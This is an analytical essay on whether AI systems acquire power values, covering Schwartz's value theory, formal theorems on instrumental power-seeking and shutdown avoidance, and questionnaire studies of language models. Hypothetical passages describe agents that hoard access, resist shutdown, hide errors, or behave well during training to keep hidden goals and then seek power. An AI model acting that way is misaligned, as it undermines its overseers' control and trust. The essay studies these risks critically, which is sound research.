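# The risks of AI systems that take on values of power, wealth and public image

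## What power values are, and what it means for an AI system to have them

In the psychology of human motivation, power values cover the wish for social status, control over people and resources, and a good public image. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the category in 1992 as part of a general theory of values, and researchers have since measured it with his questionnaires in more than sixty countries. Some AI researchers now apply his vocabulary to machines. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, learn from human writing, in which people boast, compete, flatter and give orders. Companies also tune AI systems on ratings and clicks, which can reward displays of status even if nobody intended that. How worrying this is depends partly on what it means to have a value, which is much clearer for people than for machines.

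### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Caring about success at work, in sport and among friends counts as a value, unlike wanting to win tomorrow's match. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from requirements that every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of the group. He defines power as "social status and prestige, control or dominance over people and resources".

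Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement are opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, and benevolence, which is concern for the people one deals with regularly. Schwartz calls this axis self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. The second axis is openness to change versus conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition.

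Power and achievement are easy to confuse because both concern the esteem of others. Achievement is about showing competence in what one does, whereas power is about getting or keeping a dominant position in the wider social system. For example, a surgeon is pursuing achievement if she wants colleagues to see her do a difficult operation well, and power if she wants to become and remain head of the department.

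The circle also implies that if a behaviour correlates most strongly with power, its correlations with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle and turn negative somewhere near benevolence and universalism. Researchers have found evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The pattern is a useful check on claims about power values, because a high power score without it may well reflect something else.

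### Dominance, resources and face

The original Schwartz Value Survey is a list of 56 or 57 abstract terms, which respondents rate from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Five of the terms concern power: social power, authority, wealth, preserving my public image, and social recognition. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) leaves social recognition out of the power score because its meaning varies across cultures.

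These items differ enough that a person might care about one and not the rest. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, therefore divided the circle more finely, into 19 values. They first looked at how items had clustered in 344 earlier samples from 83 countries, then wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. Three of the 19 come from the old power category.

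| Narrower value | Goal | Terms in the original survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Power through control over people | Social power, authority |
| Resources | Power through control of material and social resources | Wealth |
| Face | Security and power through keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation | Preserving my public image, social recognition |

Face differs from the other power values because it is tied to security as well as power. Prestige helps a person to command others, but guarding one's reputation is also a defence against shame. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, places face on the border between self-enhancement and conservation, and his definition of power there no longer mentions status or prestige. The meaning of "power" therefore varies somewhat with the year and the instrument. This matters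 for work on AI because a chatbot that hid its errors to look competent would be acting on face and perhaps on no other value in the table, and a questionnaire without face items would miss it.

### Scoring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Older versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) had no items for face, as Schwartz and colleagues note. Its merit is simplicity. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate how much that person resembles them, choosing from six answers that range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait, for example, describes a man who thinks it important to be rich and wants expensive things. The questionnaire never uses the word "value". *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) recommends a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, a large recurring poll. Schwartz and his collaborators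 had simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

Scoring takes a few steps. The 21-item form assigns 1 to "very much like me" and 6 to "not like me at all", so the analyst first reverses the numbers to make high mean important. The raw power score is then the average of two items, numbers 2 and 17, according to the scoring guide from GESIS, a German social science institute. Finally the analyst subtracts the respondent's own average over the whole questionnaire:

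power score = average of the power items − average of all items

Suppose that Ana and Ben both average 3.0 on the power items, which corresponds to "a little like me". Ana sees something of herself in nearly every portrait and averages 4.2 over all items, so her power score is 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2. Ben identifies with few of the portraits and averages 2.5, so his score is 3.0 − 2.5 = +0.5. Although their raw averages for power are the same, power is well below average among Ana's priorities and above average among Ben's.

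Schwartz regards this correction as critical because people use rating scales differently and because, on his account, the trade-off between competing values guides behaviour. Researchers can instead keep the raw scores and control for each person's average in the statistical analysis. Both methods measure each value relative to the person's other values. Ben's +0.5 could mean that he wants power badly or only that he wants everything else less, and one centred score can rise only if others fall. The same caution applies to language models, which researchers now test with these questionnaires.

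Two items are also a weak basis for a score. Schwartz reports that internal consistency, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the items for a value agree with each other, averages .57 across the ten values in the 21-item version and .77 in the newest, 57-item version. Stability over time looks better. Power scores correlated at .84 when students in Israel took a version of the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, and at .77 when students in Germany did so six weeks apart.

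### Where people rank power, and how those who prize it behave

On average, people rate power as the least important of ten values. Schwartz and Bardi compared ratings from three sets of people: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. Power ranked last in all three, with mean ratings of 2.35, 2.38 and 2.39, and benevolence ranked first, with means between 4.59 and 4.72. Ratings vary between groups, but American students, who rated power at 2.67, well above the student average, still ranked it last.

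Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain this by the needs of groups. Groups depend on cooperation, and the pursuit of dominance often means harming or exploiting others, so parents and teachers have little reason to encourage it. Another possible explanation is that people do not admit to wanting power. Schwartz and Bardi cite some evidence against this from Finland and Israel, where people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably do not report different values. However, comparing individuals would not reveal the problem if everyone understated their wish for power by the same amount.

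The clearest evidence of how power values relate to behaviour comes from a small laboratory game that Schwartz describes. Ninety participants in Israel filled in the value survey and then each divided money with an unidentified member of their own group. The cooperative option was to keep the equivalent of one euro, 20 cents less than the most a player could keep, and give the other person 80 cents. The other options maximised either the player's own gain or the player's lead over the other person. Cooperation correlated at −.37 with power values and at +.38 with benevolence values. When Schwartz split the participants at the median on both values, 87% of those high on benevolence and low on power cooperated, against 35–43% in each of the other groups. Caring about others was therefore not enough by itself, since people who rated both values highly cooperated about half as often as those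 who rated only benevolence highly.

In a separate sample of 200 Israelis, Schwartz reports a correlation of .42 between power values and problems of autocratic behaviour, meaning a tendency to manipulate, control, dominate and act aggressively towards others. Achievement correlated with these problems at .24 and universalism at −.24, as expected from their positions on the circle of values. Self-direction, the value of independent thought and action, correlated at .27, so domineering behaviour is not limited to people who want power.

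These correlations are limited evidence. A correlation of .42 accounts for about 18% of the variation between people, and one of −.37 for about 14%. Both samples are small and come from one country, and the theory's founder, Schwartz, reported both results. As he stresses, the designs are correlational, so they cannot establish that power values caused the behaviour. In experiments by other psychologists, bringing a value to mind changed what people did, which supports the view that values in general affect behaviour. These experiments also suggest that a value does so only when something in the situation activates it. Someone who values power may behave well until they have to compete for a promotion. Outside the laboratory, the associations are often weaker still. In a sample of 2,849 Italian voters, power values correlated at only .14 with voting for the centre-right.

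### The case for ordinary ambition

Wanting status or money is a normal part of human life, and a good deal of useful work depends on it. Schwartz and Bardi argue that a society that rejected all self-interested desires would frustrate its members, who would then stop contributing. They suggest that societies probably need to treat the pursuit of power as somewhat legitimate, both to motivate people to work for the group and to justify the hierarchies that all societies have. Wanting resources can also be a reasonable response to circumstances. People who live through economic hardship and social upheaval give power and security more weight than people who live in comfort, whereas Schwartz notes that people tend to give most other values less weight when they cannot attain them. Power values also vary across respectable occupations, and few people would consider the higher-scoring ones harmful.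 In one Israeli comparison, students of economics and business averaged 3.54 on power, while humanities students averaged 2.66.

An AI system therefore does nothing wrong just by serving someone's power values. A chatbot that helps a nurse negotiate a raise, or a small firm repair its reputation after a bad review, is doing its job. A system that treated every such request as suspect would be irritating, and most unfair to people with little status or money.

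The argument is much weaker as a defence of a system that wants power for itself. Schwartz and Bardi's reasons for tolerating ambition concern people, who have needs of their own and may withdraw their effort if others ignore those needs. Software may not need a similar concession. The human findings also suggest looking at which values give way when power is at stake, since some interest in status shows up nearly everywhere.

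### How a model could acquire a value

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting how each text in a huge collection continues. At this stage, the model can continue a warlord's speech as easily as a monk's sermon. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. The next stage is usually training from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model rates more highly. For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, developers also reward success that a program can check.

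Power values could enter at any of these points. Pretraining enables a model to express almost any value that people have written down, and the later stages change which values it expresses by default. For example, if the people who compare answers favor confident ones, training may reward looking competent over admitting doubt, even though no one intended this. Instructions can also introduce power values. A company that tells its sales agent to act like a ruthless negotiator is using value prompting, which does not change the model's parameters.

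### Held, expressed and promoted values

Schwartz describes human values as beliefs tied to emotion. A claim that an AI system has power values need not imply that it has such beliefs. It can mean that the values guide the system's own choices (held values), that its output expresses them (expressed values), or that it selects content or people in a way that rewards those values (promoted values). Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

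If an agent that manages a company's computer accounts kept giving itself administrator rights in task after task, and resisted giving them back even when they didn't help with the work, there would be reason to say that it holds a power value. An agent that collects access because it helps with the assigned task is showing instrumental power-seeking, which may be just as dangerous but has a different source.

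*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) examines the values that language models express. The study took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from human readers and further morals from seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. It compared the morals in several ways, including by Schwartz's values. The leading models' morals resembled the human ones and pleased human judges, but they varied less between languages and clustered on a narrower set of widely shared values. These results are evidence of what models write when asked for a lesson, but not of what they would do with a budget or a subordinate. The prompts also told the models to answer as a native speaker from a particular country, so some of the values they expressed belong to that role.

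A social media feed is the standard example of promoted values. Engagement ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply or share. If users engage more with posts about luxury cars and celebrity feuds, those posts rise, and people who want an audience learn to produce more of them. The feed then promotes power values, even though its ranking formula may contain no notion of status.

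Psychologists routinely infer the values people hold from the values they express in questionnaires. Evidence like the money game, in which people's answers on paper predicted their choices when something was at stake, justifies this inference. A language model can produce equally fluent answers without any such link to its behavior, and the correlations found in humans don't establish that link for a model. Researchers have to show for each kind of system that its answers predict its conduct.

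### Three feared harms

Mistreatment of individuals is the most direct harm that people fear from AI systems with power values. A system might bully, manipulate or deceive the person it deals with, or sacrifice that person's interests to its own position or its owner's. Psychological research on human power values is more relevant to this fear than to the others, because the game and the study of autocratic behaviour both concern how one party treats another.

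Entrenchment means that an existing ranking of people or groups becomes harder to change. A hiring tool that had learned the usual deference to famous universities could cause entrenchment without being unkind to anyone, by passing over the same sort of applicant thousands of times. The relevant values here are mostly ones the tool promotes, and giving it a questionnaire would be a poor way to find them.

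Influence becomes concentrated when fewer people, firms or systems shape a growing share of decisions or opinions. Power values can make this worse if a system or its owner uses a strong position to strengthen it further, but influence can also become concentrated without them. A modest and benevolent assistant would concentrate influence if a billion people consulted it. A low power score would therefore offer some reassurance about mistreatment but very little about concentration.

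## Theoretical arguments that a system may seek power nobody gave it as a goal

A system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Money, computing time, access to accounts and staying switched on help with most goals, so an agent that plans well may seek them whatever its developers asked it to do. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi still needs electricity to do so. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same useful steps. Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known statement in 2012.

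In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues from the premise that power is useful for pursuing objectives. He is explicit that he does not assume AI systems will seek power because humans do.

### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a corridor with three rooms, choose one and stay there for good. It has four possible end states. An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal might draw a reward for each end state independently from the same distribution. Each end state then has a one in four chance of carrying the highest reward, and a robot that plans perfectly will choose the one that does. The robot therefore has a three in four chance of entering the corridor, even though nobody gave it power as a goal.

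Small changes to the example show which assumptions carry the result. The figures below take rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Version of the example | Chance that the corridor is the better choice |
|---|---|
| As described | 75% |
| The corridor puts the robot in a random room | 50% |
| The robot cares only about the reward at its next step | 50% |
| Entering the corridor costs 0.25 | About 50% |
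| "Off" consists of three separate states, and the robot picks one | 50% |
| The designers give "off" the highest reward | 0% |

The result therefore depends on control over the outcome, patience, low costs, a particular way of counting states, and ignorance about the goal. The figure stays at 75% even without independence, as long as no end state has an advantage beforehand and there are no ties.

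### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states that carry rewards. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 expresses the agent's patience, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average ability to achieve goals from there:

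power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the measure finite for very patient agents. In the robot example, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

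Their result holds for "most" reward functions in a special sense. They take one reward function and consider every way of assigning its rewards to the states. If the robot's end states pay 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible orders. "Off" receives the 10 in only six of them, so the corridor is the better choice in the other 18. More generally, suppose one option contains a relabelled copy of everything that another option offers. Every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller option then has a partner, with some rewards swapped, that favours the larger one, so at least as many assignments favour the larger option as the smaller.

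For choices between actions, this proof requires that the agent cannot reach the same states by another action, and Turner and colleagues concede that the necessary symmetries are hard to satisfy. They prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to settle in any given state when they could settle in several others. Researchers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

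Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some of the reordered versions are more likely than others in practice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires only that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. Any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes meets this condition.

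### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not choose goals at random, so counting all conceivable goals may tell us little about trained systems. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They use the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

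Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or go on to states it never saw in training, n of which it can revisit indefinitely. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these n states produces a goal that makes the agent avoid shutdown. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the swap changes no reward the agent received there. Each goal that leads to shutdown therefore has n counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to stay on. This is again three in four for n = 3, and 99% for n = 99.

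Krakovna and Kramar state their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, there are finitely many states and actions, and the new situation never leads back to a state from training. Shutdown gives a reward only once, whereas the other states give one at every visit. The assumption that training picks at random among the compatible goals seems the hardest to defend. If training favours goals that treat new situations much like familiar ones, counting the compatible goals does little to predict which one the agent learns.

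### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that instrumental convergence conflates whether power is useful to have with whether it is rational to pursue. The second question also depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, since either would delay the delivery.

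Gallow then grants the assumption that an agent's desires are random and asks what follows from it. In a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. He does find three biases:

- Agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29%.
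- They lean towards keeping their present desires, at least in many simple decisions.
- They lean towards choices that allow more choices later, as in the robot example.

None of these biases favours power in the ordinary sense. Gallow's best illustration is an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so a random agent that sticks to its plans will probably play. Keeping options open can thus conflict with staying alive. Wiping out humanity might also reduce an agent's later choices, since people tend to create new decisions for it. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in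 *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

### How much power, and for which agents

To support the fear of an AI takeover, one has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, not just that they would have some interest in power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power but do not necessarily destroy every competitor.

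Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish this. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and it would apply equally to an agent that wanted to save the whales. He also suggests that developers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then go to Dreamland. That would be an easy fix for the danger, unless a clever agent saw that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown loses its support too.

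His other main objection is that the reorderings do not show what a particular agent is likely to do. An agent with rewards of 10 for "off" and 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms switches itself off, and the 18 reorderings that favour the corridor play no part in its decision. They would matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most reorderings of the man's values favour a crime, but this does not make him likely to commit one. Thorstad had also objected in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they should not.

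The objection about reorderings seems right for any agent whose values are already known. For future systems, the dispute becomes how reliably training instils values, and Thorstad's evidence on that is weak. He asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. That answer is evidence only of the values the model expresses, which may differ from those it holds.

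### What survives the objections

Tarsney (2025) gives a careful reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Like Gallow, he assumes random goals, but he does not assume that the desirability of one outcome is independent of the desirability of others. He requires that no outcome has an advantage beforehand, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

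Tarsney proves that if one situation offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will give up something or take some risk to get there. Survival usually qualifies, provided that a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, get whatever would have followed its death. This comparison does not depend on counting states, so Dreamland does not affect it.

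Real options are rarely so easy to compare, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first option, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it raises that outcome's probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Whichever option is ranked as giving more power, the ranking fails to predict one of these choices.

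The prediction becomes stronger as the power available approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless pursuing it had very serious downsides or their prospects were already excellent. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument about a world with many strong competitors. More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. If a group of friends would all defer to anyone who suggested a pizza topping, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. His result therefore makes it reasonable to expect power-seeking by default from capable planners whose goals are unknown, but it does not show that training will fail to remove it.

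### Selection for influence

Another argument does not require AI systems to plan cleverly. If systems differ in how much influence they tend to gain, firms copy the successful ones, and the copies inherit this tendency, then systems that gain influence will spread, even if nobody wants them to and the systems have no such aim. For example, if 10% of the agents in use tend to secure wider access for themselves, and firms copy these agents 10% more often than the rest in each round of renewals, they will be in the majority after 24 rounds.

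The arithmetic is sound, but the conditions may not hold. Customers and developers choose which systems spread, and if they prefer agents that ask permission, the same process favours restraint, much as breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves. Developers can also redesign a system between versions instead of copying it. Carlsmith notes that evolution often selected directly for power-seeking in humans and that some proposed training methods partly resemble evolution. But he takes seriously the possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways is not very hard if developers actually try, and evolution was not directed at that goal. The argument is strongest where influence brings in revenue and the harm falls on outsiders, because the people who choose the system then have little reason to object.

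Selection could also happen during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a model with unwanted goals could behave well because it expects penalties otherwise. The good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goals behind it, and the model seeks power more openly once it detects that training is over. The model must already have these goals and understand its situation, so this explains only how the goals might persist, not where they come from.

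### Telling a means from an end

A system that learned from people to value power for itself would differ from all of these, because it would keep seeking power after an instrumental seeker had stopped, when more power no longer helped with its goal. In the robot example, suppose the rooms pay 3, 2 and 1, and an experimenter gradually raises the reward for switching off. An instrumental robot gives up the corridor once "off" pays more than 3. If the robot also values having the choice at 2, it stays until "off" pays more than 5. The difference of 2 is how much task reward the robot will sacrifice for power.

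To test whether a real agent values power itself or seeks it only as a means, an experimenter could provide all the access a task needs and then offer more that would hinder the work, or ask for the access back once the work is done. The experimenter could also switch to a task for which control is useless, where instrumental seeking should fade. An interest in status or public image where neither has any practical use would be another sign of power values. Based on the circle of values, a system that had absorbed the human pattern should also give less weight to the welfare of others, while an instrumental seeker need not. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a high score for power gained in a text game or simulation unless the design includes such comparisons.

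Even these tests can mislead. If a goal has no natural end, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more resources may always help, so the agent never stops acquiring them. An agent may also keep spare access for tasks it expects later, and one that learned in training to seek reward might try to control whatever produces it. An agent can also come to value a means for its own sake. Thorstad mentions one that learned to open chests with keys and, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests.

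## What language models say about power when questioned

Researchers can look for power values more easily by questioning a model than by taking away an agent's access. Questionnaires already exist, a model can answer thousands of items quickly, and researchers can compare its answers with people's. Most of these studies find that language models rate power low. One large study from 2026 seems to find the opposite, but most of the disagreement probably comes from how it scored the answers.

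### Giving a questionnaire to a model

People usually fill in a questionnaire once, but models need more careful testing because a small change in wording can change their answers. Even an identical prompt can produce different answers when the system picks its words partly at random. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji for social media posts, repeating each question five times with the randomness set low. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions, although both were highly consistent on mathematics problems.

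Researchers therefore ask each question many times or in many versions and average the results. They may reword the question, reverse the order of the answer options, or describe a situation first. The scoring can follow the same steps as for people, including subtracting the respondent's overall average.

Early studies used the existing questionnaires. In 2024, Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave one of Schwartz's questionnaires to four chatbots and found that they put less weight on power than people do. One problem with this method is that the models' training data probably includes these questionnaires and much writing about how people answer them. Another is that many items are abstract, and it is unclear what a chatbot's agreement with "I am talkative" would mean.

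### Value Portrait

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, avoided both problems by making new items from realistic questions. They chose 104 queries from conversations with chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each, which made 520 items. Then 681 people, about 46 per item, rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item PVQ.

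An answer became a power item if people with higher power scores tended to find it more like their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least .3. To test a model, Han and colleagues had it rate the same answers on the same six-point scale. They used three wordings, each with the options in both orders, and set the randomness to zero. They then subtracted the model's average rating over all items from its average for each value, so a score of 0 means the model rated that value's items the same, on average, as all the items.

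Most of the 44 models scored low on power, achievement and tradition, and high on benevolence, security and self-direction. These are some of the results:

| Model | Power | Achievement | Tradition | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.22 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| o3-mini | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
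| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.20 | −0.34 | −0.55 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.39 |

Power scored below zero in 35 models, at zero in three and slightly above zero in six small ones. It was the lowest of the ten values in only two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. In most of the others, tradition or achievement was lowest. The models therefore do not simply reproduce the average human ranking, in which power comes last.

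In small models, scores near zero may mean only that the model hardly distinguishes between the items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores, for example, all lie between −0.03 and 0.07. In the Qwen2.5 family, the variance of the ten scores rose from 0.002 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.249 in the 14-billion-parameter model, whose power score was −0.37. Newer models have since replaced all 44, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

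A great strength of the method is that nobody has to judge which value a text expresses. Han and colleagues checked such judgements in two older datasets, where annotators or language models had labelled texts with values. They took 20 items from each and asked people how well the texts matched what they themselves would say or do. Only one item from the first dataset and two from the second correlated with the value on their label. With 40 people per item, the check must have missed some real correlations, but the result is still poor.

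However, some of the items in Value Portrait are puzzling. One answer to "What is love?" describes it as a combination of emotional connection, shared experience and dedication. It counts as a power item because it correlates at .33 with people's power scores, and it correlates negatively with benevolence. It's hard to see why power-minded people would be more likely to think this about love. Some of these correlations are probably accidental. The 520 answers and ten values give 5,200 correlations, and with 46 raters per answer, roughly 200 would pass the threshold by chance. Han and colleagues found 549 that did. But accidental items would mostly pull a model's score towards zero, so they don't explain why the larger models score clearly below zero.

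### Lessons drawn from stories

Wu and Piper also found little emphasis on power, without asking the models anything about themselves. They compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each moral with any of Schwartz's ten values that applied. Relative to the other values, the 392 morals from models expressed security and benevolence more often than the human ones did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often.

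The two labellers, GPT-4o and Gemini, gave the same label in 85.3% of cases, and both sets of labels put the differences between humans and models in the same order. But GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, while Gemini labelled only 4.8% that way. Both labelled nearly all of the models' morals as expressing at least one. Because the percentages depend so much on the labeller, the order of the differences is better evidence than any of them.

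Power was already one of the rarer values in the human morals, and it was rarer still in the models' morals. A system that tends towards the most common lesson would produce the same pattern even if it had no particular attitude to power. This may partly explain other low scores too.

### The study of 106 models

Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on religion, politics, economics and social life. They put each question in 625 settings, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risks to the community and the respondent's place in a hierarchy. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores from 0 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They also sorted the human respondents into five types.

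Zhang and colleagues call one of these types the Dynamic Challenger. It covers 10.5% of respondents and scores 0.85 on stimulation (the value of excitement and novelty), 0.69 on power and 0.65 on self-direction. This type is the closest match for nine of the twelve models that the study lists as closed-source frontier systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2. They conclude that the values of language models correspond to a minority "defined by extreme power orientation".

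The study's tables give little sign that the models themselves score high on power, which would make this finding alarming. They list the three highest values of 22 models. The nine frontier models nearest the Dynamic Challenger all have stimulation first, and none has power in its top three. Of the 22, only Hunyuan 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, has power in its top three. Zhang and colleagues report a power score for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its score of 0.44 is well below the Dynamic Challenger's 0.69, and the model is closest to a different type.

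A model can be nearest to a type without sharing all its traits. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on stimulation, 0.45 on power and 0.80 on self-direction. On these three values alone, its straight-line distance from the Dynamic Challenger is 0.30. Suppose another type has the same power and self-direction scores as the model but scores 0.50 on stimulation. The model's distance from that type is 0.45. The model counts as a Dynamic Challenger because of its stimulation score, even though its power score is much lower than the type's.

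The human type nearest to a model may also be far from it. GPT-5 is 0.97 from the average human respondent, farther than the Dynamic Challenger, at 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 has stimulation as its second-highest value, yet its nearest human type scores close to zero on stimulation.

### Why the scores may mislead

Several choices in the scoring could have pushed models towards the Dynamic Challenger. The most doubtful is that Zhang and colleagues let five language models decide by majority vote which values each survey question measured. All five matched a question about how important friends are with stimulation and conformity, although caring about one's friends is a standard example of benevolence in Schwartz's theory. A model that calls friends very important therefore earns points for stimulation (excitement and novelty), the value that brings most of the frontier models close to the Dynamic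 Challenger. The result of Han and colleagues' check on older datasets is another reason to doubt labels of this kind.

The power score may also be based on very few questions. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of changing the values of two small models, and every change in power in their comparison tables is close to a multiple of one sixth. Averaging two questions with four answer options each would produce this pattern. This is only an inference, and it does not fit a rise from 0.44 to 0.85 that they report outside these tables. If it is right, one unusual answer could change a model's power score substantially.

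Zhang and colleagues also don't describe subtracting each respondent's overall average from their scores. One of their human types, with 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, which would be impossible if they had done so. The types therefore partly separate people who agree with many statements from people who agree with few. A model that readily agrees with statements will tend to land near a type with high scores, regardless of how much it prioritizes power.

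In the study's main table, power ranks second among the ten values for the average human respondent, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found that it ranked last in all their samples. The ranking may be a simple mistake, since the table also contradicts the text's description of two of the human types. If it isn't, the scoring inflates power for people as well as for language models.

The clash with Value Portrait therefore seems to come mostly from mapping and scoring. The study of 106 models gives no good reason to think that leading models value power highly, but it doesn't establish that they rate it low either. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could rescore the answers with centred values and a mapping checked against people, which would be a better test than asking the models more questions.

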